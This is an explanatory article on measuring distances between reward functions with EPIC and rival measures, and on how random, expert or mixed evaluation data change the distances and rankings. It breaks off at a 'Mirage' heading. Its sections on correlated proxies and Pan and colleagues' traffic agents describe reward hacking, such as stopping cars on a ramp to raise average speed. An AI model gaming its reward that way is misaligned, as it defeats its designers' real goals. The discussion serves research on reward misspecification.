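# How the choice of evaluation data changes measured differences between reward functions

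## Reward functions and how the distance between them is measured

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program, or a robot controlled by one) learns by trial and error to collect reward. The reward function assigns a number, the reward, to each step the agent can take. In a game, the score can usually serve as the reward. For most practical tasks, nobody knows how to write down a reward function, so engineers fit one to data, such as human demonstrations or people's choices between pairs of behaviours. One way to judge the fitted function is to measure its distance from a reward function they trust. Methods available since 2020 measure this distance directly, by comparing the numbers the two functions give on a sample of steps. The result depends partly on where the sample comes from. Steps from a randomly acting agent and steps from an expert can give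 different distances for the same pair of functions, and sometimes a different ranking of several candidates.

### One errand, with numbers

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a robot that shops for someone who loves apricots, tolerates plums and hates durians. The paper's example has no numbers, so the ones here are made up. The robot starts at home, where it can either stay or walk to the market. Staying earns 0 and ends the errand. Walking earns −1 because it takes time. At the market, the robot can buy apricots for a reward of +10, plums for +4 or durians for −6, and any of these purchases ends the errand.

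"At home", "at the market" and "errand over" are states. Walking and buying are actions. A transition is a triple of state, action and next state, and the reward function R(s, a, s') assigns a number to each transition. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and a rollout is a recorded run of a policy. A rollout's discounted return is the sum of its rewards, with each reward multiplied by the discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, once for every step before it. With γ = 0.9, walking and buying apricots returns −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. Plums return 2.6, durians −6.4, and staying home 0. An optimal policy has the highest expected return, which here means buying apricots. A Markov decision process consists of the states, actions, discount factor, starting state, reward function and dynamics, which are the probabilities of each next state after an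 action.

Suppose the robot has learned a slightly wrong reward function, with the values of plums and durians swapped. On an ordinary day this does no harm, because apricots still rank highest. In an apricot shortage, however, the robot buys durians. Under the true reward function, or ground truth, it gets −6.4 when it could have got 2.6, so it loses 9. This loss is called regret, and it is the true return an agent loses by following a policy optimised for another reward function instead of the best policy.

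### Why not train an agent on each reward function?

The usual test of a learned reward function is to train an agent on it and look at the agent's rollouts. This catches a lot, but it only tests behaviour in the environment at hand, so it would have passed the fruit robot on any day with apricots in stock. The test can also reject a good reward function, because the agent may do badly when the training has failed. Wulfe and colleagues (2022) criticise the test for this in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, saying that it conflates faults of the reward with faults of the algorithm that optimised it.

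Training is also slow. Gleave and colleagues timed 25 comparisons among five reward functions in PointMass, a toy task where a point accelerates left or right along a line. They estimated a little over four hours for training agents, with three repeats each. A quick version of their direct comparison took 17 seconds and gave 95% confidence intervals no wider than about 0.023, on a scale from 0 to 1. But their high-precision version took nearly two hours, so in a task this small the time saved depends on the precision needed. The time saved should matter more in tasks where training is hard.

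Direct comparison requires a reference, and a ground-truth reward function is rarely available outside benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues suggest either fitting a substitute to a large set of human data, or measuring the distances among many learned reward functions and trusting the larger clusters, because several methods have then reached similar answers. The second suggestion seems unreliable to the extent that the methods share data, since they can then share errors that come from the data.

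A distance also cannot replace training for finding out which reward function trains a good agent soonest. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports on searches that revise a reward function over several rounds. The distance from each round's best reward function to a reference reward had almost no relation to the benchmark score of the trained policy. The pooled rank correlation was −0.08 on a set of simulated robot tasks and +0.08 on a set of locomotion-style physics tasks, although on single tasks it reached 0.4 in either direction. The search produced better policies without getting any closer to the reference. So a candidate can be far from the reference and still train well on the task, and the distance measures agreement between the reward functions themselves.

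### What a plain difference gets wrong

Skalse (2025), in *STARC*, gives two reasons why the obvious measure of this agreement, the mean squared difference between two reward functions over a list of transitions, is unsuitable. Multiplying a reward function by a large constant makes its squared difference from the original very large, but does not change how it orders policies. If a reward function's values are all tiny, the squared difference between it and its negative is close to zero, but the two order all policies in opposite ways.

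Rescaling alone would be easy to fix. Potential shaping, which engineers use to help agents learn faster, is harder to deal with. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, explains it with a bicycle that must travel along a row of places to a goal. Each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100, without discounting. To speed up learning, one might add 3 for every step in the right direction. A step forward then gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so the bicycle can ride back and forth forever, gaining 1 per lap, without reaching the goal. Klassen quotes a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which a simulated bicycle did something very similar, circling its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

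The repair is to charge for going back what one pays for going forward. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add to each transition the term

γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the row, a step forward gives a reward of 2 and a step back gives −4. A step forward followed by a step back therefore gives a total of −2, the same as under the original reward.

This is safe in general because the intermediate potentials cancel when the discounted shaping terms are added up along a rollout. After T steps, only γ^T Φ(last state) − Φ(first state) remains. The first term goes to zero as T grows, if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Every policy that starts in the same state therefore loses the same amount, Φ(first state), and the ranking of the policies stays the same. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024)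 describes the potential as a credit that each state holds in advance. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that when the starting state is random, all policies lose the average potential of the starting states. Tasks that end need one more condition, because the last potential no longer goes to zero by itself. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard convention, which sets the potential to zero in every terminal state.

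Shaping can produce a large squared difference without changing the returns, as the fruit robot shows. Let the market have potential 10 and the other states 0. Walking now earns −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, apricots earn 0, plums −6 and durians −16. Four of the five rewards have changed, but the returns are still 8 for apricots, 2.6 for plums, −6.4 for durians and 0 for staying home. Averaged over the five transitions, the squared difference between this harmless version and the true reward function is 76.2. It is only 40 for the faulty reward function that buys durians in a shortage, so someone who picked the closer candidate would pick the faulty one.

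Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that shaping preserves the optimal policy, and also that nothing else is safe in general. Apart from shaping and positive rescaling, any change to the reward can lead to worse policies unless one knows more about the environment. This gives a natural definition of sameness. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ are equivalent if, for some λ > 0 and some bounded potential Φ,

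R₂(s, a, s') = λR₁(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

for every transition. A constant bonus on every step is covered too, since with γ below 1 a potential of c/(γ − 1) in every state adds exactly c. All the reward functions equivalent to a given one form its equivalence class, and they share their optimal policies under any dynamics and any starting state.

A useful distance should be zero between any two reward functions in such a class. A metric cannot meet this requirement, because it is zero only between identical objects. Wulfe and colleagues, like Gleave and colleagues before them, instead require a pseudometric, which is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality but can be zero between different objects. The triangle inequality is useful when the true reward is hard to query. One can build a stand-in within a small distance ε of the true reward, and a candidate's distance from the true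 reward is then at most its distance from the stand-in plus ε.

### The EPIC distance

Gleave and colleagues built such a pseudometric, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) places EPIC and its successors in the same line of work. EPIC remains in use, and its successors are easiest to understand as changes to it. EPIC first removes the shaping, then correlates what is left.

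The first step, canonicalisation, turns each reward function into a standard version. It relies on the average reward for leaving a state x, written M(x) = E[R(x, A, S')]. Here A is a random draw from a chosen distribution over actions, S' is a random draw from a chosen distribution over states, and E is the average over the draws. The canonical reward is

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γM(s') − M(s) − γE[M(S)].

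Lower-case s, a and s' denote the transition being evaluated, and S is a second random state, drawn independently of S' from the same distribution. The canonical reward is the original reward plus the discounted average reward for leaving the next state, minus the average reward for leaving the present state, minus a constant. Gleave and colleagues describe shaping as moving reward in time, and the canonical version undoes this by making the average reward for leaving each state zero.

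To see why the shaping cancels, add γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to R and follow each piece through the formula.

- The first term changes by γΦ(s') − Φ(s).
- Every step that leaves s' now loses Φ(s'). The formula multiplies the average of those steps by γ, so the second term brings in −γΦ(s'), which removes half of the change.
- Every step that leaves s loses Φ(s). The formula subtracts that average, so Φ(s) comes back and removes the other half.
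- What remains are average potentials of randomly drawn states. They sum to zero, because S and S' come from the same distribution.

Nothing in this argument requires the distributions to be realistic. Any choice cancels the shaping.

The second step is the Pearson distance between the two canonical rewards. One draws transitions from a coverage distribution, the distribution over transitions on which the comparison takes place, evaluates both canonical rewards on them and computes their correlation ρ. The distance is

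√((1 − ρ) / 2).

The Pearson distance is 0 for perfect agreement (ρ = 1), about 0.71 for no linear relation, and 1 for perfect opposition. Correlation ignores positive rescaling and constant shifts, so λ does not affect the distance. EPIC still relies on the squared difference, because the Pearson distance is half the root-mean-square difference between the two canonical rewards after each is shifted and rescaled to mean zero and variance one.

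Small problems allow exact calculation of these distances, and Gleave and colleagues calculated them for four hand-written reward functions on a three-by-three grid. Two of the functions, Sparse and Dense, look different, but Dense is a rescaled and shaped version of Sparse, so the distance between them is 0. The other two, Path and Cliff, have a distance of 0.27, even though they lead to the same optimal route along the middle row when every move succeeds. Their optimal routes differ on a slippery grid, because under Cliff it becomes better to accept a penalty of 1 for walking along the top row than to risk a fall with a penalty of 4.

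*Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses EPIC to check reward models that score a task from images, and describes EPIC as capturing only the differences that affect optimal behaviour. This is true if one considers behaviour in every environment with the same states and actions. But in one fixed environment, EPIC can also capture differences that don't affect optimal behaviour, as Path and Cliff show.

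Larger problems require sampling one batch of transitions for the correlation and a second batch of states and actions for the averages inside the canonical reward. Every member of the first batch is then evaluated against every member of the second. In their main experiments, Gleave and colleagues used 32,768 samples for each batch, which required about a billion reward queries. The 2026 work on iterative reward design used batches of 1,024 and 128.

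### Where the data enter

The coverage distribution, the most visible choice of data, determines how much each disagreement counts. If two reward functions differ only at the market, the measured distance between them will be large on a sample full of market transitions and very small on a sample from the robot's walk. Gleave and colleagues' slides give the rule of thumb that narrow coverage overestimates similarity and broad coverage underestimates it. A narrow sample misses places where the reward functions differ, while a broad one includes disagreements that no sensible agent would encounter. The rule can fail when a narrow sample happens to be concentrated where the functions disagree.

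*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* takes its transitions from rollouts of a competent policy, so the distance reflects states that a successful agent visits. This choice is defensible but fairly narrow. The paper's finding that all the designed rewards are far closer to the reference than chance applies to those states, and could be weaker on data from an agent that performs poorly.

Data enter a second time through the state and action distributions in the canonical reward. These do not affect whether shaping cancels, but they do affect the canonical values of reward functions that really differ. Gleave and colleagues work out how much. Change the reward of a single transition, from x by action u to x', by some amount λ. The correction that canonicalisation applies then shifts by as much as

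λ × (1 + γP(x)) × P(u) × P(x'),

where P is the probability of that state or action in the chosen distributions. An oddity on a common transition thus spreads into the canonical values of other transitions, and an oddity on a rare one hardly does. This is their reason for preferring broad distributions here. In practice they derive both distributions from the coverage distribution, by counting how often each state and action appears in it, so a switch from random to expert rollouts changes everything at once. An experiment of this kind cannot tell which of the two entrances caused a change in the distance.

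If the reward depends only on the state the agent arrives in, the data used for canonicalisation do not affect the distance, because all three averages in the formula above are constants and adding constants does not change a correlation. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026), a benchmark for predicting rewards in new domains, deals with rewards that depend on the state alone, and it skips canonicalisation and uses the plain Pearson distance. The benchmark computes one distance per trajectory and averages them, so the trajectories themselves serve as the coverage data.

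When a reward function is learned, data also enter the comparison a third way, through training. The function's values are reliable, if at all, only near the transitions it was fitted on, and elsewhere they are extrapolated. In their maze experiments, Gleave and colleagues fitted some models on fresh batches from the coverage distribution. They trained others on 100,000 steps of expert demonstrations using adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function by learning to tell the expert's behaviour from an agent's. If the evaluation data resemble one candidate's training data but not another's, the comparison is arguably biased.

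Gleave and colleagues prove that the distance between equivalent reward functions is zero whatever distributions one picks. The exception is when the canonical reward never varies across the samples, because the correlation is then undefined. Their sampled estimates for equivalent pairs in PointMass were below 0.001. So if a distance changes with the data by more than sampling error, the two reward functions are not equivalent.

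A distance of zero does not prove that two reward functions are equivalent. A state absent from both the coverage distribution and the state distribution has no effect on the distance, whatever its rewards. Suppose the fruit robot's data come only from days when it bought apricots. The data then include no purchases of plums or durians, and the faulty reward function agrees with the true one on everything they do include, so the distance is zero. A state absent only from the coverage distribution can still affect the distance, because canonicalisation combines states and actions freely and can bring in a transition that no rollout contains.

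How much a change of data matters depends on what the distance is for. The change can affect the distances themselves (value sensitivity) or the order of the candidates by their distance from the ground truth (rank sensitivity). If distances of 0.10 and 0.30 become 0.20 and 0.60, both have doubled but the order is the same. If distances of 0.30 and 0.31 trade places, the values have barely moved, but someone choosing between the two candidates would now choose differently. In the PointMaze experiment, Gleave and colleagues found that the EPIC distances of their learned reward models varied by up to nearly a factor of two across three sources of data, while the order stayed the same. Someone who only has to pick a candidate can ignore much of this value sensitivity, but it matters to someone who wants to accept any reward function below a fixed threshold or use the distance in a bound on regret.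 The order is most likely to change when the candidates make their mistakes in different places, because a change of data then makes one candidate's mistakes count for more and the other's for less.

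## A four-action example: three sets of data, three rankings

Changing the evaluation data can change the ranking of candidate reward functions even in a very simple problem. In this example, a machine has four buttons, a, b, c and d. Pressing a button gives a reward and leaves the machine unchanged, so there is only one state, and a transition is a choice of button. The true rewards are 3, 2, 1 and 0, respectively. Three candidate reward functions, X, Y and Z, each give the wrong reward for at least one button. The numbers are invented, and chosen so that the candidates make their errors on different buttons.

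- X gives (2, 3, 1, 0), so it swaps the two best buttons.
- Y gives (3, 2, 0, 2), so it is right about the two best buttons and wrong about the two worst.
- Z gives (3, 2, 1, 4), so it is right about everything except d, the worst button, which it rates highest.

An agent optimised for X presses b and earns 2 when it could have earned 3, so its regret is 1 per press. An agent optimised for Y presses a and has no regret. An agent optimised for Z presses d, earns nothing and has a regret of 3. Y is therefore the best candidate by regret, followed by X and then Z.

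With one state, EPIC reduces to a Pearson distance in which each button is weighted by its share of the data. This is because canonicalisation subtracts the same average reward from every button, and subtracting a constant doesn't change the correlation. Changing the data can therefore affect the distance only through the coverage distribution, so the example isolates that effect.

Suppose three people measure the distances on different data. The first records an agent that presses buttons at random, so each button makes up a quarter of the data. The second records a fairly good expert, who presses a 70% of the time, b 28%, and c and d 1% each. The third pools equal amounts of both, which gives weights of 0.475 for a, 0.265 for b, and 0.13 each for c and d.

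### One distance in full

On the expert's data, the weighted average of the true rewards is 0.70 × 3 + 0.28 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 2.67, and the weighted average of X is 2.25. The next step is to subtract each average from its rewards and multiply the two deviations for each button.

| Button | Weight | True reward minus 2.67 | X minus 2.25 | Weight × product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.70 | 0.33 | −0.25 | −0.0578 |
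| b | 0.28 | −0.67 | 0.75 | −0.1407 |
| c | 0.01 | −1.67 | −1.25 | 0.0209 |
| d | 0.01 | −2.67 | −2.25 | 0.0601 |

The last column adds up to the covariance, −0.1175. Squaring the deviations and averaging them with the same weights gives the variances, 0.3011 for the true reward and 0.2675 for X. The correlation is therefore

ρ = −0.1175 / √(0.3011 × 0.2675) = −0.414,

and the distance is √((1 + 0.414) / 2) = 0.841. X agrees exactly with the true reward about c and d, but those buttons make up only 2% of the data. On the other 98%, X rises where the true reward falls.

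The same arithmetic gives the other eight distances.

| Candidate | Regret | Random data | Expert data | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0.316 | 0.841 | 0.413 |
| Y | 0 | 0.493 | 0.207 | 0.390 |
| Z | 3 | 0.775 | 0.378 | 0.694 |

From closest to farthest, the order is X, Y, Z on the random data; Y, Z, X on the expert data; and Y, X, Z on the mixture. Only the mixture matches the order by regret. Someone who relied on the random data would choose X and lose 1 on every press. The expert data correctly rank Y first, but they also make Z look much better than X. If Y were unavailable, someone relying on them would choose Z, which sends the agent to the worst button.

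### The data decide which mistakes count

The average squared gap between the two standardised reward functions is 4D², where D is the Pearson distance, a relation Gleave and colleagues use in their proofs. Each button contributes a share of that average, so we can trace each distance to particular buttons.

On random data, 4D² for X is 0.4, and a and b contribute 0.2 each. On expert data it is 2.83, and all but 0.01 still comes from a and b. The expert presses these two buttons nearly all the time, so the swap, which gave X the smallest 4D² of the three on random data, now gives it the largest. Y and Z have their mistakes on c and d, which go from half of the data to 2%, so 4D² falls from 0.97 to 0.17 for Y and from 2.4 to 0.57 for Z.

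This reweighting is the more obvious of two mechanisms, and it explains how a reward function can look good on an expert's data and still be dangerous. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds it into a definition of reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the reward it was given and badly on the one its designers meant. A reward function is a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward on the states and actions that some base policy visits. The two may differ by any amount on state-action pairs that the base policy rarely or never visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy gives less true reward than the base policy earns.

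Their definition uses the same correlation as the button example. With the expert as the base policy, Z has a correlation of 0.71 and qualifies as a proxy. The expert earns 2.67 per press on average and an agent optimised for Z earns 0, so this is reward hacking. With the random agent as the base policy, Z's correlation is −0.2, so Z is not a proxy and the definition does not apply. X is a good proxy on the random agent's data, with a correlation of 0.8, but not a proxy on the expert's. Laidlaw and colleagues deliberately accept this dependence on the base policy because they think designers usually have some typical behaviour in mind when they write a reward function. That seems right, but it also means that a high correlation is a reason to trust a reward function only while the agent behaves in roughly that way, and training is usually meant to change the agent's behaviour.

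### The data also set the scale

The size of the changes also depends on how much the rewards vary within each dataset, because EPIC standardises the rewards before comparing them. The weight on d falls by a factor of 25 between the random and the expert data, but d's contribution to Z's 4D² falls only by a factor of about three, from 1.8 to 0.56. Nearly all the expert's presses earn 3 or 2, so the standard deviation of the true reward drops from 1.12 to 0.55, and that of Z from 1.12 to 0.50. Z overrates d by 4 in both datasets, but after standardisation the gap at d grows from 2.7 to 7.5, and its square from 7.2 to about 56.

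One can separate this normalisation from the reweighting with a small rearrangement. When two reward functions R and C have similar spreads, 4D² is very nearly

Var(R − C) / (σ_R σ_C),

where Var(R − C) is the variance of their difference and the σ's are their standard deviations. The numerator holds the mistakes and the denominator holds the scale. Putting the expert's weights in the numerator while keeping the denominator from the random data shows what reweighting would have done alone.

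| Candidate | Random data | Expert weights, old scale | Expert data |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.316 | 0.40 | 0.841 |
| Y | 0.493 | 0.10 | 0.207 |
| Z | 0.775 | 0.18 | 0.378 |

Reweighting alone produces the order Y, Z, X. The change of scale then roughly doubles all three distances without changing the order. The order stays the same partly because the spread of the true reward enters every candidate's correlation as the same factor, so it cancels in comparisons between candidates. Only the candidates' own spreads can affect the order, and on the expert's data these are nearly equal (0.52, 0.53 and 0.50). Normalisation could also reorder candidates if their spreads changed by very different amounts when the data changed.

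Normalisation matters more to someone who uses a fixed threshold. Suppose a team accepts any reward function within 0.2 of the true one. With the expert's weights, Y and Z would both pass on the old scale, but neither passes on the actual scale, even though the candidates and their mistakes are the same.

Statisticians call this effect range restriction. In *Correlation in restricted ranges of data*, Bland and Altman (2011) discuss a study of 150 diabetic patients with a correlation of 0.85 between waist size and body mass index. The study's researchers split the patients by body mass index, found that the correlation was weak or absent in the middle groups, and concluded that waist measurements were especially important for those patients. Bland and Altman reply that narrowing the range of body mass index would have weakened the correlation anyway. They show this with measurements from a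 thinner population, where the overall correlation is 0.82 and the correlation within every group is lower, although the fitted line would be the same in each group apart from chance. They conclude that a correlation depends on the population as well as on the two variables.

Their rule holds for X, whose mistakes stay in the data when the range shrinks. It does not hold for Y and Z, because the expert's narrow data remove most of their mistakes along with most of the range. Their correlations therefore rise, from 0.51 to 0.91 for Y and from −0.2 to 0.71 for Z. So a narrow sample can raise or lower an EPIC distance, and one cannot tell which without knowing where the candidate is wrong.

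A narrow range also makes the distance sensitive to individual data points. *Development and validation of an integrated wearable system for continuous cardiorespiratory monitoring* describes a sensor tested on healthy young adults, whose blood oxygen after exercise varied only between 96% and 99%. The correlation with a reference device was low, and changing one of the twenty readings by a few percentage points changed it noticeably. The expert's data have the same weakness. In a sample of 100 presses with exactly the expected counts (70, 28, 1 and 1), Z's distance is 0.378. Replacing one press of b with a press of d raises it to 0.497. In about 37% of random samples of that size, d does not occur at all. Z then matches the true reward on every press in the sample, so its distance is 0 and nothing can rank above it.

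### The same effect in trained agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, measured a similar effect in simulations of traffic, epidemic policy, blood-sugar control and an Atari game. They trained agents on flawed reward functions, then computed the correlation between the flawed and true rewards on 30 rollouts from each of two versions of an agent, one from the first 1% of training and one that scored highest on the flawed reward. The reward functions were the same for both versions, so only the behaviour that supplied the data differed. The correlation was lower for the highest-scoring version, though usually still high.

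In one of the traffic tasks, the true goal was a short average commute and the flawed reward was a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge cars from a ramp onto the highway with little disruption. Larger networks learned to stop the cars on the ramp, because this kept the many cars already on the highway from having to slow down. This raised the average speed but lengthened the average commute, since the stopped cars never reached their destinations. This was the only task in which the flawed reward and the true reward were negatively correlated. In most of the others, agents could hack the flawed reward even though its correlation with the true reward was strongly positive, like Z's correlation of 0.71.

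Reweighting probably explains a large part of the lower correlations, with the trained agent seeking out the places where the two rewards disagree. But a trained agent also tends to behave more uniformly than a beginner, which narrows the range of rewards and could lower the correlation by itself. Pan and colleagues' comparison does not separate these two effects. Reporting each reward's standard deviation next to the correlation would help to tell them apart.

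### How much expert data?

Mixing random and expert data gives the same order as regret only when the expert's share is between about 45% and 84%. Below that range X looks closer than Y, and above it Z looks closer than X. The equal mixture in the table above is just inside the range, and its margin is thin, with Y at 0.390 and X at 0.413. When a quarter of the data come from the expert, X is at 0.357 and Y at 0.436, so X again looks closer. At three quarters the order is right by a wide margin, with Y at 0.341, X at 0.517 and Z at 0.631.

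The distances change unevenly as the share of expert data grows. When half of the data comes from the expert, X's distance has moved less than a fifth of the way from 0.316 to 0.841. The random half still contains many low rewards, so the variance of the true reward is 1.12, close to the 1.25 of the random data. The variance falls to 0.80 when three quarters of the data is from the expert and to 0.30 when all of it is. Most of the drop in variance comes in the last quarter, so a sample that is 90% expert data can give quite different distances from one that is all expert data.

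The range that works also depends on the candidates. Suppose Y's rating for d were 2.9 instead of 2. Its agent would still press a and have no regret, but its distance on the equal mixture would be 0.525, compared with 0.413 for X, so the ranking would be wrong again. With three quarters expert data, Y would again rank first, at 0.468 against 0.517. If Y's rating for d were 3.1, its distance on the equal mixture would rise only from 0.525 to 0.552, but its regret would jump from 0 to 3 because Y would now rate d highest. Regret depends on which button a candidate rates highest, while the distance averages over all the buttons, so someone who does not already know where the candidates are wrong cannot work out the right share of expert data in advance.

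## The PointMaze experiment: random, expert and mixed rollouts

The button example used invented rewards. Gleave and colleagues tested how the choice of data affects the measured distances for trained reward functions. They used a simulated task called PointMaze, where a point has to get around a wall to reach a goal. The task has a training maze and a test maze, which differ only in the position of the wall. All the data used to compute the distances come from the training maze.

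The experiment used three kinds of rollouts. In the random rollouts, the agent picks every action uniformly at random. In the expert rollouts, it follows a policy trained on the true reward, so most of its transitions lie at or near the goal. In the mixed rollouts, control switches between the random policy and the expert with a 5% chance at each step, so each policy acts for about 20 steps at a time on average.

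### Four learned reward functions and a trap

Four of the candidates are learned reward functions. Regress is a neural network fitted directly to the true reward of each transition, over 10 million steps. Pref is fitted to comparisons between pairs of five-step stretches of behaviour. A program with access to the true reward picks the better stretch in each pair. The other two come from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which learns only from expert demonstrations. The AIRL SO reward depends only on the state, while the AIRL SA reward also depends on the action. The experiment uses no human data, so human error does not affect any of the candidates.

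Gleave and colleagues designed the fifth candidate, Mirage, by hand to make their measures give misleading results. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the true goal. The spot is far from the start and on the other side of the wall. A random agent rarely reaches it, and the expert has no reason to go there.

They also tested each candidate by training a new agent on it from scratch and recording the agent's true return. The table gives EPIC distances from the ground truth in thousandths, so 35.8 means 0.0358. Returns in this task are negative, and values closer to zero are better.

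| Reward function | Random | Expert | Mixed | Return, training maze | Return, test maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regress | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Pref | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL SO | 572 | 520 | 404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL SA | 776 | 930 | 894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 17.0 | 0.05 | 397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

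Agents trained on Regress and Pref do about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. Pref's agent beats that agent in the test maze, presumably by luck. The other three candidates produce bad agents in both mazes.

### The order holds, but the candidates are far apart

The four learned reward functions keep the same order (Regress, Pref, AIRL SO, AIRL SA) on all three kinds of data. Each function's distance varies by less than a factor of two across the data, and Pref's varies the most, from 56.8 to 100. Gleave and colleagues conclude from this that EPIC is robust to the choice of data.

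It would be a weak test of robustness, though, if the candidates were easy to tell apart, and these mostly were.

AIRL SO is always at least five times as far from the ground truth as Pref, so changing the data, which moves each distance by less than a factor of two, cannot reverse their order. The same reasoning rules out a reversal in four of the six pairs. The order could change only between Regress and Pref or between AIRL SO and AIRL SA, and even in those pairs the farther candidate is always at least a third farther away than the nearer one.

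An earlier version of the paper reports the same experiment with a different set of trained reward functions, and there the choice of data changed the order of two closer candidates. AIRL SO had a smaller distance than AIRL SA on random data (488 against 548) and expert data (600 against 614), but a larger one on mixed data (395 against 390). The gap of 5 on mixed data is small but larger than the sampling error, with 95% intervals of 393 to 397 and 388 to 392. It is unclear which order was right, because AIRL SA produced the better agent in the training maze (−6.91 against −28.5) and AIRL SO produced the better one in the test maze (−11.7 against −28.5).

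AIRL SA's distance on mixed data was 390 in the earlier version and 894 in the later one, a factor of 2.3. Switching among random, expert and mixed rollouts never changed a learned reward function's EPIC distance by that much in either version. Other settings may have changed between the versions, but this suggests that retraining a reward function can matter more than the choice among these three kinds of rollouts. The confidence intervals are within 1% of the mean for all four learned reward functions, but they do not include variation from retraining, because they come from repeating the measurement on 30 fresh samples with the same trained reward functions.

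### Two rival measures

The claim of robustness is partly a comparison with two simpler measures, which Gleave and colleagues devised as baselines.

Episode return correlation (ERC) applies the Pearson distance to whole rollouts. It computes each rollout's discounted return under both reward functions, then correlates the two sets of returns across rollouts. This takes little compute, and it is a natural choice because agents are supposed to maximise returns. But range restriction affects whole rollouts too. Expert rollouts are probably very similar, so small errors in a candidate reward function can lower the correlation a lot.

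ERC also fails to remove shaping when runs start in different states. Shaping subtracts the potential of the starting state from the return, which leaves a correlation unchanged only if every run starts in the same state. Suppose the fruit robot starts half its runs at home and half at the market, and both reward functions receive a potential of 1,000 at the market. Every run from the market then returns 1,000 less under both functions, so the returns correlate almost perfectly, however differently the two functions reward fruit. If the potential is instead 1,000 in one function and −1,000 in the other, the correlation is close to −1. In PointMass, ERC assigned large distances to some pairs of equivalent reward functions.

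ERC is useful when the candidate rewards have similar shaping. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Gleave and colleagues compared rewards for running with rewards for backflipping. The EPIC distance was about 0.71 for all such pairs, which means no linear relation. ERC distances were lower when both rewards favoured the same direction of travel, a real similarity that EPIC did not detect.

The other baseline, nearest point in equivalence class (NPEC), is based on the smallest difference between the true reward and any version of the candidate, where a version is the candidate rescaled by a positive factor with any shaping added. This difference depends on the scale of the true reward, so NPEC divides it by the smallest difference between the true reward and a zero reward with shaping added. The result is 0 if some version of the candidate matches the true reward. It can't exceed 1, because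 the candidate can be scaled down to almost zero, leaving almost only the shaping. NPEC is not a pseudometric, because swapping the two reward functions can change its value.

Positions in the maze are continuous, so it is impossible to search every possible potential, and Gleave and colleagues instead trained a neural network to find a good one. If training stops short of the best potential, the numerator and denominator are both too large, and their quotient can be too high or too low. Expert data seem to make this error much worse. The NPEC distance from the ground truth to itself should be zero, but it was 0.01 thousandths on mixed data and 3.17 on expert data.

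### The baselines change their ratios more than their order

These are the distances under both baselines, again in thousandths.

| Reward function | ERC, random | ERC, expert | ERC, mixed | NPEC, random | NPEC, expert | NPEC, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regress | 9.99 | 90.7 | 2.43 | 1.42 | 38.9 | 0.35 |
| Pref | 24.9 | 360 | 19.6 | 8.51 | 1333 | 9.74 |
| AIRL SO | 549 | 523 | 240 | 817 | 2706 | 488 |
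| AIRL SA | 803 | 722 | 964 | 1067 | 2040 | 1039 |
| Mirage | 35.3 | <0.01 | 166 | 0.68 | 6.30 | 597 |

ERC ranks the four learned reward functions in the same order on all three kinds of data, as EPIC does. NPEC's order changes only on expert data, where AIRL SA moves ahead of AIRL SO. This swap means little because both values are more than double the theoretical maximum of 1,000, so they contain large errors, and the 95% interval for AIRL SA reaches 4,378, well above AIRL SO's mean.

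Changing the evaluation data mostly affects the ratios between the distances that the baselines measure. Under NPEC, AIRL SO is 96 times as far from the ground truth as Pref on random data, but only twice as far on expert data. The ratio falls from 22 to 1.5 under ERC and from 8.3 to 5.2 under EPIC. Pref is closer to the ground truth in all of these comparisons.

Part of NPEC's ratio may come from its units. The paper's settings use squared error as the loss for NPEC, so each reported value is probably one mean square divided by another, while EPIC is on the scale of a root mean square. Taking square roots would turn 96:1 into about 10:1, close to EPIC's ratio on random data. The ratio on expert data would become 1.4:1. NPEC would still be more sensitive than EPIC, but by much less than in the raw figures.

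EPIC has a clearer advantage for someone who uses a fixed threshold. Any threshold between 100 and 404 accepts Regress and Pref and rejects both AIRL rewards on all three kinds of data. No such threshold exists for NPEC, or for ERC, where Pref's distance on expert data (360) is larger than AIRL SO's on mixed data (240). The experiment therefore supports a claim of robustness for EPIC, but mainly for its distance values and only for the learned reward functions.

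The slides by Gleave and colleagues give a rule of thumb that narrow coverage makes reward functions look more similar. Expert data are narrower than random data, and they bring Regress and AIRL SO slightly closer to the ground truth but move Pref and AIRL SA farther away. The rule therefore holds for only two of these four learned reward functions, whose errors can be anywhere.

### Mirage

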